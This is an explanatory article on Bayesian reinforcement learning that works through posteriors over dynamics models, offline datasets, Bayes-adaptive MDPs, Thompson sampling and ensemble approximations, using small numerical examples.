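# Bayesian reinforcement learning with a posterior over dynamics models

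## What is a posterior over dynamics models?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act from the rewards that follow its actions. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't know the rules that determine how its environment changes from one state to the next, so it holds a probability distribution over what they might be. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey of the field, traces the idea to the control theory of the 1960s, where it was called dual control. Much recent work applies it to a harder case, in which the agent must learn everything from a fixed dataset.

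### The decision problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states s, actions a, a transition model T(s'|s,a) giving the probability of each next state s', a reward r(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and J(π,T) denotes its expected value when policy π acts under transition model T. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

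Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V(s'), where V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a).

Given T and r, an agent can compute the best policy. This computation uses T at every step, so an error in T at one state spreads to the values of all the states from which the agent can reach it.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot try actions during training, usually because trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. It is given a dataset D of transitions (s,a,r,s') that another policy, the behaviour policy, produced. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard setting, in which the agent does not know the behaviour policy, and that policy may have depended on the whole interaction history, not just the current state.

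### Bayes' rule for models

Let a candidate model consist of a transition model T and a reward distribution R(r|s,a). Before seeing any data, the learner spreads probability over the candidates; this is the prior, b₀. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each candidate by the probability which that candidate gives to the data, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. For an offline dataset, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a rule of this form:

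b(T,R) ∝ b₀(T,R) × Π_i T(s'_i|s_i,a_i) R(r_i|s_i,a_i),

with one factor pair for each transition i in D. The result, b, is the belief, or posterior over models.

With finitely many candidate models, the belief is a list of weights w_i, one per model. Suppose two candidates differ only in their predictions for one action, which can lead to state A or state B. The probability of A is 0.8 under model 1 and 0.5 under model 2, and both models start with weight 0.5. If 8 of 10 transitions in D go to A, the observed sequence has probability 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067 under model 1 and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.0010 under model 2, so w₁ rises to about 0.87.

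The rule omits the behaviour policy's action probabilities because they cancel. The full probability of a trajectory includes, at every step, the probability that the behaviour policy picks the recorded action after the recorded history. This factor is the same for every candidate model, so it appears in the numerator of Bayes' rule and in every term of the sum in the denominator, and can be divided out. *Bayesian Bellman Operators* (2021) shows the same cancellation for a related posterior, where the density of the sampled states also cancels. Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning*, concludes that every policy that gives the observed data non-zero probability leads to the same posterior, provided that the prior does not depend on the policy.

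This is convenient because the learner need not know who collected the data, or whether several policies did. But it requires that, given the history, the policy not depend on the hidden model, a condition that *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) uses in its derivation. A plant operator who avoids a certain valve because of what they already know about it violates this condition. Their avoidance is evidence about the dynamics, and the formula leaves that evidence unused. The behaviour policy also matters because it determines which actions appear in D.

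### The exact case: counting

For finite sets of states and actions, the posterior has a simple exact form. For a given state–action pair, the unknown next-state probabilities form a vector p with one entry per possible successor. The Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over such vectors, with density proportional to the product of the terms p(s')^(c(s')−1), where the positive numbers c(s') act like counts of imaginary earlier observations. If D contains n(s') transitions from this pair to s', the likelihood is the product of the terms p(s')^n(s'). Multiplying the prior density by this likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior is also a Dirichlet distribution, with c(s') + n(s') in place of c(s'). A prior is called conjugate when the posterior belongs to the same family. Most authors also assume that the vectors for different pairs are independent, so a table of counts holds the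 entire posterior over transitions, and each new transition adds 1 to a single cell.

With only two possible successors, A and B, the Dirichlet distribution is called a Beta distribution. Suppose the prior is Beta(1,1), which is flat between 0 and 1. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) calls prior counts of 1 a common choice when there is no better information. If the agent tries an action ten times and reaches A eight times, the posterior is Beta(9,3). The posterior mean for the probability of A is 9/12 = 0.75, with a standard deviation of about 0.12.

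The posterior mean is 0.75, below the observed frequency of 0.8, because the prior pulls it toward 0.5. *EUBRL* (2025) decomposes the posterior mean into a weighted average of the observed frequency, with weight n/(n + c₀), and the prior mean, with weight c₀/(n + c₀), where n is the number of tries and c₀ is the sum of the prior counts. Here n = 10 and c₀ = 2, so the mean is 10/12 × 0.8 + 2/12 × 0.5 = 0.75. For an untried action, the data have zero weight, so the mean stays at 0.5 and the standard deviation at about 0.29.

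The same method works for rewards. If an action gives a reward of either 1 or 0 with an unknown probability, observing a reward of r turns Beta(x,y) into Beta(x + r, y + 1 − r). Three rewards of 1 in ten tries turn Beta(1,1) into Beta(4,8), which has a mean of one third. For real-valued rewards, Dimitrakakis uses a Normal-Gamma prior, which jointly covers the unknown mean and variance of a normal distribution. The posterior estimate of the mean is again an average of the prior mean and the sample average, weighted by counts.

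*Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013), which first appeared in 1999, pointed out that most actions lead to only a few states, but that with a Dirichlet prior over a large state space, it can take many examples for the posterior to reflect this. With 1,000 states, a prior count of 1 for each, and an action that always leads to the same state, ten tries raise the mean probability of that state to 11/1,010, or about 1 per cent. After 1,000 tries it is still only about one half. In continuous spaces, a table of counts is not feasible. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses counts for discrete problems and an ensemble of neural networks for continuous ones.

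### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even someone who knew that A has probability 0.8 could not be sure of the next outcome. This randomness in the environment itself is aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the true probability. It is reflected in the width of the Beta distribution, and more tries reduce it. If the next outcome is scored 1 for A and 0 for B, and p is the probability of A, then the variance of the outcome is the average of p(1 − p) over the belief, which is the aleatoric part, plus the variance of p, which is the epistemic part.

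| Data on the action | Belief about p | Mean | Standard deviation | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 8 of 10 to A | Beta(9,3) | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.173 | 0.014 |
| 80 of 100 to A | Beta(81,21) | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.162 | 0.002 |

A hundred tries remove almost all of the epistemic part. The aleatoric part settles near 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and more data will not lower it.

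The distinction does not affect predictions over a single step. After averaging over the belief, the untried action leads to A with probability 0.5, the same as the probability of heads for a coin that the learner knows to be fair. Over two tries, the fair coin comes up heads twice with probability 1/4, while the untried action leads to A twice with probability 1/3, because the outcome of the first try is evidence about the second. A policy can benefit from this evidence only if the belief changes while the agent acts. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) keeps the posterior fixed after fitting it to the dataset, whereas a Bayes-adaptive MDP updates it after every step.

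### What a fixed dataset leaves open

An agent with access to the environment could learn what an untried action does by trying it. An offline agent cannot, and more data of the same kind do not help. If a state-action pair never occurs in D, the product in Bayes' rule has no factor for it, so under independent priors the posterior for that pair equals the prior. For example, two models may agree on the tried action but disagree on the untried one, after which one gives A a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9. Both assign D the same probability, whether it holds ten transitions or ten million, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.

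Chen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that many MDPs can behave identically on the dataset and still differ elsewhere. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, make the same point about the best-fitting model, which the data determine only on the state–action pairs in D. They illustrate it with a two-armed bandit, a problem with two actions and no changing state, whose dataset covers only one arm. They trained an ensemble of reward models on this dataset, and the models' predictions differed about ten times as much for the unseen arm as for the seen one.

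In the counting model, the width of the belief about an untried action comes entirely from the prior. If the learner had started from Beta(20,20), the untried action would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.08, smaller than that of the action tried ten times. If it had started from Beta(9,1), the mean would be 0.9 and the untried action would look like the better choice. Nothing in D contradicts either prior. Priors that link actions reduce the problem, because a model that assumes similar forces have similar effects can use data on one action to inform beliefs about its neighbours. But those beliefs then depend on the assumed link, which D cannot test where there are no data.

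### Model exploitation

A simpler approach is to fit a single model to D, without a posterior, and optimise a policy inside it. The problem with this approach is model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes how a policy optimised in an imperfect model can find transitions that the model misestimates and collect high returns there that do not transfer to the true environment.

The mechanism is a selection effect, which a small example illustrates. Let reaching A be worth 1 and reaching B worth 0. The agent can choose a familiar action, which leads to A with true probability 0.8, or any of ten untried actions, each of which does so with true probability 0.5. A single fitted model must assign a probability to each untried action, and without data that probability is more or less arbitrary. Suppose each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The largest of the ten then averages 10/11,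 or 0.91, and exceeds 0.8 about 89 per cent of the time. So even if the model is exactly right about the familiar action, the agent will usually choose an untried action that looks better but is worth only 0.5. Averaging over the Beta beliefs instead values every untried action at 0.5 and the familiar one at 0.75, so the agent chooses the familiar action. The Beta(9,1) prior would bring the mistake back, because it values every untried action at 0.9.

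*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a widely cited tutorial, warns that policies can perform substantially worse in the real MDP than a learned model predicts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two transition models exploitable if some policy π is better than another policy π' under one model and worse under the other. It proves that, for finite states and actions and any set of policies that contains an open set, two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies in the set identically or one of them makes every policy equally good. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not rule out these reversals.

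The theorem establishes that a reversal exists, but a small one may do no harm, so the same work also bounds its size. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' next-state distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. With δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) of at most 11 steps, no policy can beat another by more than 1 unit of return under one model and lose to it by more than 1 unit under the other. At γ = 0.99, a horizon of 100, the same formula rules out only reversals larger than about 50, when the highest possible return is 100. The guarantee is weaker offline because the data place no limit on δ for untried actions, and as δ approaches 1 it covers little more than single-step planning.

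### Two choices

A posterior retains the alternative models that fitting a single model discards, but it does not determine how to act on them. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, sort Bayesian methods by two choices, belief construction and policy optimisation. Belief construction turns D into weights on the candidate models, using either the likelihood of the observed transitions or a substitute for it. In policy optimisation, the objective determines how the learner handles the remaining uncertainty. The learner can maximise the average return over the belief, guard against the models in which the policy does badly, or penalise departures from a reference policy.

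Learners with the same belief can choose different actions if their objectives differ. Suppose the reward for reaching A by the untried action is 2 instead of 1. On average over the belief, the untried action is now worth 1.0 and the familiar one 0.75, so a learner that maximises the average chooses the untried action. A learner that judges each action by the worst tenth of the models for that action values the untried one at about 0.1 and the familiar one at about 0.51, so it chooses the familiar one.

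## Does the agent keep learning while it acts?

In the last example, the agent chose only once. If it acts for many steps, its actions produce new data, and taking an untried action once can reveal more about the model than the whole dataset did. The posterior does not specify whether the policy can use this new data, so the same posterior is compatible with several decision problems that have different best policies.

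### A safe and a risky action

Suppose an agent acts for 10 steps, without discounting. At every step it can choose a safe action, which gives a reward of 0.6, or a risky action, whose reward is always 1 under model A and always 0 under model B. The dataset contains only safe actions, and each model has weight 1/2.

Always choosing the safe action earns 6. Always choosing the risky action earns 10 under A and 0 under B, or 5 on average. But trying the risky action once reveals which model is true. Suppose an agent tries it once, then repeats it if the reward is 1 and switches to the safe action otherwise. This agent earns 10 under A and 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 under B, for an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5.4 = 7.7.

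The try has an expected reward of 0.5 on its own step, against 0.6 for the safe action, but it lets the agent choose better in the nine steps that follow. An agent that knows the model earns 1 per step under A and 0.6 under B, an average of 0.8, which is 0.2 more than the safe action gives. Over nine steps, the information adds 1.8 to the expected reward. Subtracting the 0.1 that the agent gave up to get it leaves a gain of 1.7, the difference between 7.7 and 6. An agent that knew the model from the start would average 8, so learning by trial loses 0.3. Ni and colleagues call such losses the cost of exploration.

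Information is worth more the longer the agent can use it. Each step of delay loses 0.2 on average, so the agent should try the risky action first, and should not try it at all with only one step left. If the risky action ended the episode under B, the agent could never use what it learned, and the best policy would be to stay safe throughout. Trying can be worthwhile even when A is unlikely. If A has weight w, trying first earns 10w + 5.4(1 − w), which is more than the 6 from always staying safe whenever w is above about 0.13.

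7.7 is an average over the belief. If B is true, the agent loses 0.6 by trying, so an agent that optimizes an objective such as CVaR, which counts only the worst outcomes, may choose the safe action. Ni and colleagues found the same asymmetry in the two-armed bandit from the previous section, where the familiar arm gives a reward of 1 half the time. Their agent, trained to maximize average return, briefly explored the unseen arm during a 100-step test and then committed to one arm. Compared with an agent that always chose the familiar arm, it earned slightly less when the unseen arm was worse and clearly more when the unseen arm was better.

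### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

The policy that earns 7.7 is the solution to a Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP). The name goes back to Duff (2002), *Optimal learning*, a doctoral thesis on computing such solutions. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* explains that the unknown parameters of the system become part of its hidden state, as in dual control.

The state of a BAMDP is a pair (s,b), the physical state together with the current belief. After action a, the agent observes a reward r and a next state s', and applies Bayes' rule to this single transition:

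w'_i ∝ w_i T_i(s'|s,a) R_i(r|s,a).

The new weights w'_i make up the new belief b'. They depend only on the old weights and the latest transition, so the pair (s,b) contains everything the agent needs to predict the next pair. A BAMDP is therefore itself an MDP, and one whose dynamics the agent knows. Its Bellman equation is

Q*(s,b,a) = Σ_i w_i Σ_{r,s'} R_i(r|s,a) T_i(s'|s,a) [r + γV*(s',b')], where V*(s,b) = max_a Q*(s,b,a).

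A policy that always picks the action with the highest Q* is Bayes-optimal. The equation has no exploration bonus, so information has value only because V* is evaluated at the new belief b', where the agent may be able to choose better than at b. Chen and colleagues apply the same equation to an ensemble of K neural networks, each starting with weight 1/K.

The example has no changing physical state, so the value depends only on the belief and the number of steps left, n. Once the agent knows the model, the n remaining steps are worth n under A and 0.6n under B. While both models have weight 1/2, the risky action is worth 0.5n + 0.5 × 0.6(n − 1) = 0.8n − 0.3. The safe action is worth 0.6 plus the value of the same belief with one fewer step left. With one step left, the safe action is worth more (0.6 versus 0.5). The risky action is better with two steps left (1.3 versus 1.2) and with ten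 (7.7 versus 7.5).

Solving each model separately and averaging the resulting Q-values is a shortcut that leaves out the value of learning which model is correct. Under A, with ten steps left, the safe action followed by the best play is worth 9.6 and the risky action 10. Under B they are worth 6 and 5.4. The averages are 7.8 for safe and 7.7 for risky, so an agent using the shortcut chooses the safe action, and it makes the same choice at every later step. Each model's Q-values are calculated as if the agent will act optimally for that model from the next step on, whatever it does now. The averages therefore give the agent no reason to give up reward to find out which model is correct.

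The survey describes one correction that adds the value of perfect information to each action's average. This is the expected gain from learning the action's true Q-value, counting only cases where that knowledge would change the agent's choice. It is 0.5 × (10 − 7.8) = 1.1 for the risky action and 0.5 × (7.7 − 6) = 0.85 for the safe one. The totals are 8.8 for the risky action and 8.65 for the safe one, so the agent tries the risky action. But the correction is only an upper bound on the value of what the agent can learn in one step. It adds 0.85 to the safe action's average, although taking that action reveals nothing about which model is true.

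Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) prove in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that the Bayes-optimal action can be one that no candidate model recommends. For example, suppose the risky action gives a reward of −10 under B instead of 0, and the agent can also inspect, which gives no reward but reveals the model. An agent that already knew the model would never inspect, but for an agent that doesn't, inspecting first has the highest expected reward, at 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5.4 = 7.2. Always playing safe earns 6, and trying the risky action first earns an expected 2.7.

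### A fresh model at every step

A learner can also leave the posterior frozen. Suppose a simulator draws a model from b, uses it for one transition, discards it and draws again from the same b. The probability of reaching s' is then

T̄(s'|s,a) = Σ_i w_i T_i(s'|s,a),

whatever happened earlier in the episode. This is the mean transition model. Planning with fresh draws is therefore ordinary planning in a single MDP. *One Risk to Rule Them All* uses this construction and calls the result a Bayesian MDP, to distinguish it from a BAMDP. Lin and colleagues also draw a new model at every step. They prove that, for a fixed posterior and policy, the sampled Bellman targets average out to the target under the mean model. The random draws add noise to the learning process, but they do not change the values on which it converges.

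In the example, drawing a new model at each step removes the reason to explore. After the risky action gives a reward of 1, its expected reward on the next step is again 0.5, because the simulator has already discarded the model that produced the first reward. The best policy is to always take the safe action, for a return of 6.

A risk-neutral planner in the mean model doesn't apply a penalty for uncertainty either, so it values the risky action exactly as it would a coin it knows to be fair. If the safe action gave a reward of 0.4, the planner would choose the risky action every time and expect a total reward of 5. Under B, it would receive 0 on all ten steps. A Bayes-optimal agent would switch to the safe action after the first 0, for an average total reward of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3.6 = 6.8. With a frozen posterior and fresh draws, only the objective can make the planner cautious.

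The alternative is to draw one model at the start of an episode and keep it. The two procedures assign different probabilities to a sequence of states:

- with a fresh model at every step, Π_t Σ_i w_i T_i(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t);
- with one model per episode, Σ_i w_i Π_t T_i(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).

A simulator that redraws the model at every step multiplies the average probabilities of the steps, whereas one that keeps the same model throughout multiplies the probabilities under each model and then averages the results. This is the difference between the fair coin and the untried action in the previous section, and it can become very large over many steps. Suppose models A and B are equally likely, and a task needs an action to succeed ten times in a row. If the action always works under A and never under B, the task succeeds with probability 1/2 when the simulator keeps the same model, but 1/1,024 when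 it redraws the model at every step.

Fresh draws can also make a policy look far better than it is. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, describe a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. An image shows which one, but the agent may misread it. Suppose the agent cannot read the image and gives each door a 1/4 chance of being the unlocked one. In the mean model, every push on the same door has a 1/4 chance of opening it, so the chance that 50 pushes all fail is less than one in a million. In the real room, a locked door stays locked, so the chance that 50 pushes on one door all fail is 3/4.

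Redrawing the model does no harm if the agent updates the belief between draws. After the risky action gives a reward of 1, the updated belief puts all its weight on A, so the next draw must be A. The probability of two rewards in a row is then 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, the same as when the agent keeps one model, whereas drawing from the frozen belief gives 1/4. By the chain rule of probability, redrawing with updates matches keeping one model for sequences of any length. Chen and colleagues rely on this in their planner, which draws each simulated next state from the weighted ensemble and then updates the weights.

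### Why the policy needs memory

In an MDP with known dynamics, an agent can act optimally using only the current state. When the model is unknown, it may also need to remember what happened earlier. The safe and risky actions are available in a single physical state, but the right choice at the second step depends on the reward from the risky action at the first.

Ghosh and colleagues' 2021 work explains this with a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. In what they call the epistemic POMDP, each episode begins with a draw of one model from the posterior. The full state consists of this model and the physical state. The model stays the same throughout the episode, and the agent sees only the physical state. A policy's expected return is then

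Σ_i w_i J(π,T_i).

They prove that if the true environment is a draw from the prior, this quantity equals the expected return in the true environment, given the data. The repeated drawing only represents ignorance about which environment is the true one. Ghosh and colleagues stress in the 2022 paper that the agent always acts in one ordinary MDP. Ni and colleagues contrast this with meta-reinforcement learning, where the agent faces a range of environments.

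If the policy may use its whole history, the epistemic POMDP and the BAMDP are the same problem. The 2022 paper proves that the policy needs only the current state and, for each model, the ratio of its updated weight to its original weight, rather than every past transition. But if the policy sees only the physical state, the same objective has a different solution. In the example, such a policy must use the same action probabilities at every step, so it cannot react to the result of a try. The best it can do is 6, even though the model stays the same for the whole episode.

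How much memory helps depends on the problem. In an experiment from the 2021 paper, an agent guessed the label of a clothing image until it was right, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess. The agent was trained with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns Q-values with a neural network. When its first guess on a new image was wrong, it repeated that guess at every later step. Two variants matched its training performance but did better on new images. One guessed at random after a mistake, and the other worked through the labels by elimination.

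Elimination is Bayes-optimal here. The best memoryless policy guesses at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of the labels' posterior probabilities. If two labels have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, elimination makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. The best memoryless policy picks the likelier label two thirds of the time and makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average. A policy that always picks the likelier label never finishes if the other label is correct, which happens a fifth of the time.

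The gap between policies with and without memory can grow without limit. The 2022 paper constructs a corridor in which the agent starts in the middle, n steps from either end, and loses 1 per step until it finds the exit. The dataset never reaches either end, so the posterior gives each end a probability of 1/2 of having the exit. An agent with memory walks to one end and, if the exit is not there, to the other. It takes n or 3n steps, so its average return is −2n. The paper proves that no memoryless policy can do better than about −n²/2. For n = 100, that is about −5,000, compared with −200 for the agent with memory. A memoryless policy that finds a dead end cannot use that information after leaving it, because the way back looks the same as the way there. Being more pessimistic does not help, because the policy still has no memory.

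In a position paper, Ni and colleagues argue that offline training should prepare a policy for this kind of adaptation. They want the policy to have memory, to keep some probability on uncertain but promising actions, and to be able to correct itself when one of those actions fails. But these benefits depend on how accurate the candidate models are. Chen and colleagues point out that every member of an ensemble may be wrong in the same region, because all of them learned from the same dataset. Updating the weights can then, at best, favour the least inaccurate of them.

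### Why exact solutions are out of reach

The Bellman equation for a BAMDP has the same form as an ordinary one, but it covers many more states. With a table of counts, every sequence of transitions can lead to a different belief. According to the survey, if any state can follow any other, the agent can reach |S|^t pairs (s,b) by step t, where |S| is the number of physical states. With 10 states and 10 steps, that is ten billion pairs. An exact planner must choose an action for all of them, although the agent will visit only a few.

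Bandits are an exception. A theorem Gittins published in 1979 shows that, with discounting, the agent can act optimally by computing one number for each action from its belief about that action alone and choosing the action with the highest number. This number, the Gittins index, is the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time over all rules for when to stop using the action. For the risky action, the best rule is to stop after a 0 and continue forever after a 1. With γ = 0.9, the index is (0.5 × 10)/(0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1), or about 0.91, so the agent should try the risky action unless the safe one gives a reward above 0.91.

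The theorem does not carry over to general MDPs, where an action also changes the agent's state and so what it can do next. In *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, Duff and Barto called the general problem intractable and proposed approximating an MDP locally with bandits.

A problem's difficulty depends partly on how long the agent can remain uncertain. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) measures this by the information horizon, the number of steps the agent needs, in the worst case, to learn everything about the environment. From then on, the Bayes-optimal policy is the optimal policy of the true MDP. The paper also proposes grouping similar beliefs, which shortens the horizon but somewhat reduces the agent's return. Most practical methods approximate the solution in other ways, such as searching a sampled tree or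 training a policy with a recurrent network.

### Thompson sampling

The agent can use much less computation by drawing one model from the posterior and acting as if it were true. Thompson proposed this for bandits in 1933, and Strens extended it to MDPs in 2000. In Strens's method, the agent draws a model, computes the optimal policy for that model, follows the policy for a while, updates the posterior and draws again. Each round requires solving only one ordinary MDP.

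Suppose the agent draws one model for the whole 10-step episode. Half the time it draws A and always plays risky, which earns 5 on average because the draw has no influence on which model is true. Half the time it draws B and plays safe, which earns 6. The average is 5.5, less than always playing safe. Thompson sampling does better over many episodes in the same environment. It takes two episodes on average to draw A for the first time, and after that the agent knows the true model. But Ghosh and colleagues (2021) judge a policy by a single test episode, and they note that thorough exploration may not raise the return before that episode ends.

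Thompson sampling explores because the models it samples vary, but it does not consider what the agent would learn from an action. It would never choose the inspection in the earlier variant, because inspecting is not optimal under either model. According to the survey, Strens's method likewise cannot deliberately choose an action whose only benefit is information.

Methods also differ in how long they keep a drawn model. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits Ortega and Braun (2010) with redrawing at every step, while Strens suggested keeping the model for an episode or for about as many steps as the agent needs to plan ahead. In the safe and risky example, redrawing at every step from the updated belief is better. The agent then has a new even chance of trying the risky action at each step, and earns about 7.5.

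This advantage disappears when the agent must take many steps in the same direction to learn anything. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) compares the two schedules on a line of states where the agent learns what it needs only at the ends. With an accurate prior, one draw per episode sends the agent straight to one end, and it learns the true MDP in a single episode. Redrawing at every step makes it move at random until it reaches an end. If each end is 50 steps away, a random walk takes 2,500 steps on average to reach one. According to the tutorial, the advantage of drawing once per episode can be arbitrarily large.

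| What the agent does | Belief used while acting | Average return over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the Bayes-optimal policy | Updated every step | 7.7 |
| Thompson sampling, new draw every step | Updated every step | 7.5 |
| Follows the best memoryless policy, one hidden model | Frozen | 6 |
| Plans in the mean transition model | Frozen | 6 |
| Thompson sampling, one draw per episode | Frozen until the episode ends | 5.5 |

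### The same name for different problems

Papers use "Bayesian reinforcement learning" for all of these approaches, and the more specific terms also vary in meaning. Lin and colleagues call the policy that maximises the average return over kept models "Bayes-optimal", but their policies see only the physical state. In the example, such a policy earns 6, while the Bayes-optimal policy of the BAMDP earns 7.7. Lin and colleagues also describe their method as a variant of Thompson sampling, but it uses the drawn models to generate synthetic transitions for training, whereas Strens's agent solves a drawn model and acts on the solution.

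"BAMDP" can also refer to different objectives. Ni and colleagues use it for the plain average over models. Chen and colleagues update the belief in the same way but subtract a penalty from the reward where the ensemble members disagree, which makes their BAMDP deliberately pessimistic.

"Frozen" is ambiguous because the posterior can still change when the neural networks are fixed. Ni and colleagues keep their networks fixed while they train the policy, but the policy remembers what it has observed during the episode and can use that memory to work out which of the fixed models fits best.

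## How is a posterior built from a fixed dataset with neural networks?

The fixed networks at the end of the last section approximate a posterior that nobody can compute exactly. Counting gives an exact posterior when there are few states. But the state of a walking robot is a list of joint angles and speeds that almost never repeats, so nearly all the counts would stay at zero. A neural network can use data on one state to make predictions about similar ones, though the learner then has to approximate Bayes' rule.

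### Why exact inference fails

A neural network computes its predictions from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let φ be the full list of them. Each φ gives one transition model, so a prior over φ is also a prior over models. Leaving out rewards, Bayes' rule reads

b(φ) = b₀(φ) Π_i T_φ(s'_i|s_i,a_i) / ∫ b₀(φ) Π_i T_φ(s'_i|s_i,a_i) dφ.

The numerator is easy to compute for any single φ. The denominator integrates it over every possible φ. With a Dirichlet prior this integral has a formula, but with a neural network it doesn't. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) point out in *SOReL and TOReL*, the preprint of *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, that the computation needed to evaluate it numerically grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A network with three hidden layers of 200 units has 80,000 weights between those layers alone, so a grid with ten values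 for each weight would have 10^80,000 points.

Some sampling methods avoid computing the denominator because they only compare the posterior probabilities of two parameter settings at a time, but they still have to explore a distribution with a huge number of separate peaks. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used 512 specialised processors to run such a sampler properly on networks of realistic size. By comparison, Fellows and colleagues ran all their experiments in a week on four graphics cards.

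### Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks

A Gaussian process puts a prior directly on functions instead of on parameters. It assumes that the function's values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, and a kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. The posterior then has an exact formula, and it approaches the prior far from the data. For example, suppose the prior variance is 1 everywhere and the correlation between values at inputs a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2). After one observation with noise variance 0.01, the posterior standard deviation is 0.10 at the observed input, 0.80 at distance 1 and almost exactly 1 at distance 3.

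*PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) uses one Gaussian process per state dimension to predict how the state changes. It chooses a policy by minimizing expected cost, averaged over the model's uncertainty. It learned to swing up and balance a real pendulum on a cart from 17.5 seconds of experience. In each round, PILCO builds a posterior from a fixed set of transitions, but it collects new data between rounds, so it isn't an offline method.

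Exact Gaussian processes don't scale to large datasets. They require a matrix with a row and a column for every transition, so a million transitions need 10¹² entries, and the time to solve the resulting linear system grows with the cube of the number of transitions. PILCO also treats the model error at each step as independent of the error at the previous step, which amounts to drawing a new model at every step. In *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen (2016) criticised this assumption and replaced the Gaussian process with a Bayesian neural network, which has a distribution over its parameters φ. They could then draw one network and use it for a whole simulated trajectory.

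Most Bayesian neural networks use a simple distribution in place of the true posterior. Variational inference might give each parameter its own normal distribution, then adjust the means and variances to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between this distribution and the posterior. KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) under P, and it is zero only if P and Q are the same. Gal and colleagues instead used dropout, which switches off units at random, and treated each random pattern as a sample. Both approximations usually cover only the area around one peak of the posterior and leave out networks at other peaks, which may fit the data equally well but make different predictions away from the data.

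### Deep ensembles

Most offline methods use a deep ensemble, a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. The learner trains N networks on the same data from different random starting parameters. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced the technique in 2017, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) made it popular for dynamics models.

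Network i takes a state and an action and outputs a normal distribution over the next state and reward, with a mean μ_i and a variance σ_i² for each dimension. Many implementations predict the change s' − s instead of s' itself. If y is the recorded value of one dimension, the training loss for that dimension is

log σ_i²(s,a) + (y − μ_i(s,a))² / σ_i²(s,a),

averaged over D. This is twice the negative logarithm of the normal density, without its constant, so minimising it maximises the likelihood. Suppose a network's predictions are typically off by 0.2. With a variance of 0.01 its loss is −0.61, with 0.04 it is −2.22 and with 0.25 it is −1.23. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the typical squared error, so each network learns its own estimate of the noise.

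A network that fits its training data almost perfectly can lower this loss without limit by shrinking the variance. Fellows and colleagues therefore keep the logarithm of the variance between two learned bounds, shared by all the networks, and add a small penalty on the gap between them. For their robot tasks, they train ten networks and keep the eight with the lowest squared error on held-out data.

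The resulting belief gives every remaining network the same weight, w_i = 1/N. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism*, call this uniform distribution the induced posterior. They measure epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement between the means,

U(s,a) = standard deviation of μ_1(s,a), …, μ_N(s,a).

As with the Beta distribution, the total variance of a prediction is the sum of an aleatoric part, the average of the σ_i², and an epistemic part, the variance of the μ_i. If five networks predict speeds of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for a familiar action, U is 0.06. If they predict −0.5, 0.2, 1.0, 1.9 and 2.4 for an unfamiliar one, the average is still 1.0 but U is 1.06.

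### Is an ensemble a posterior?

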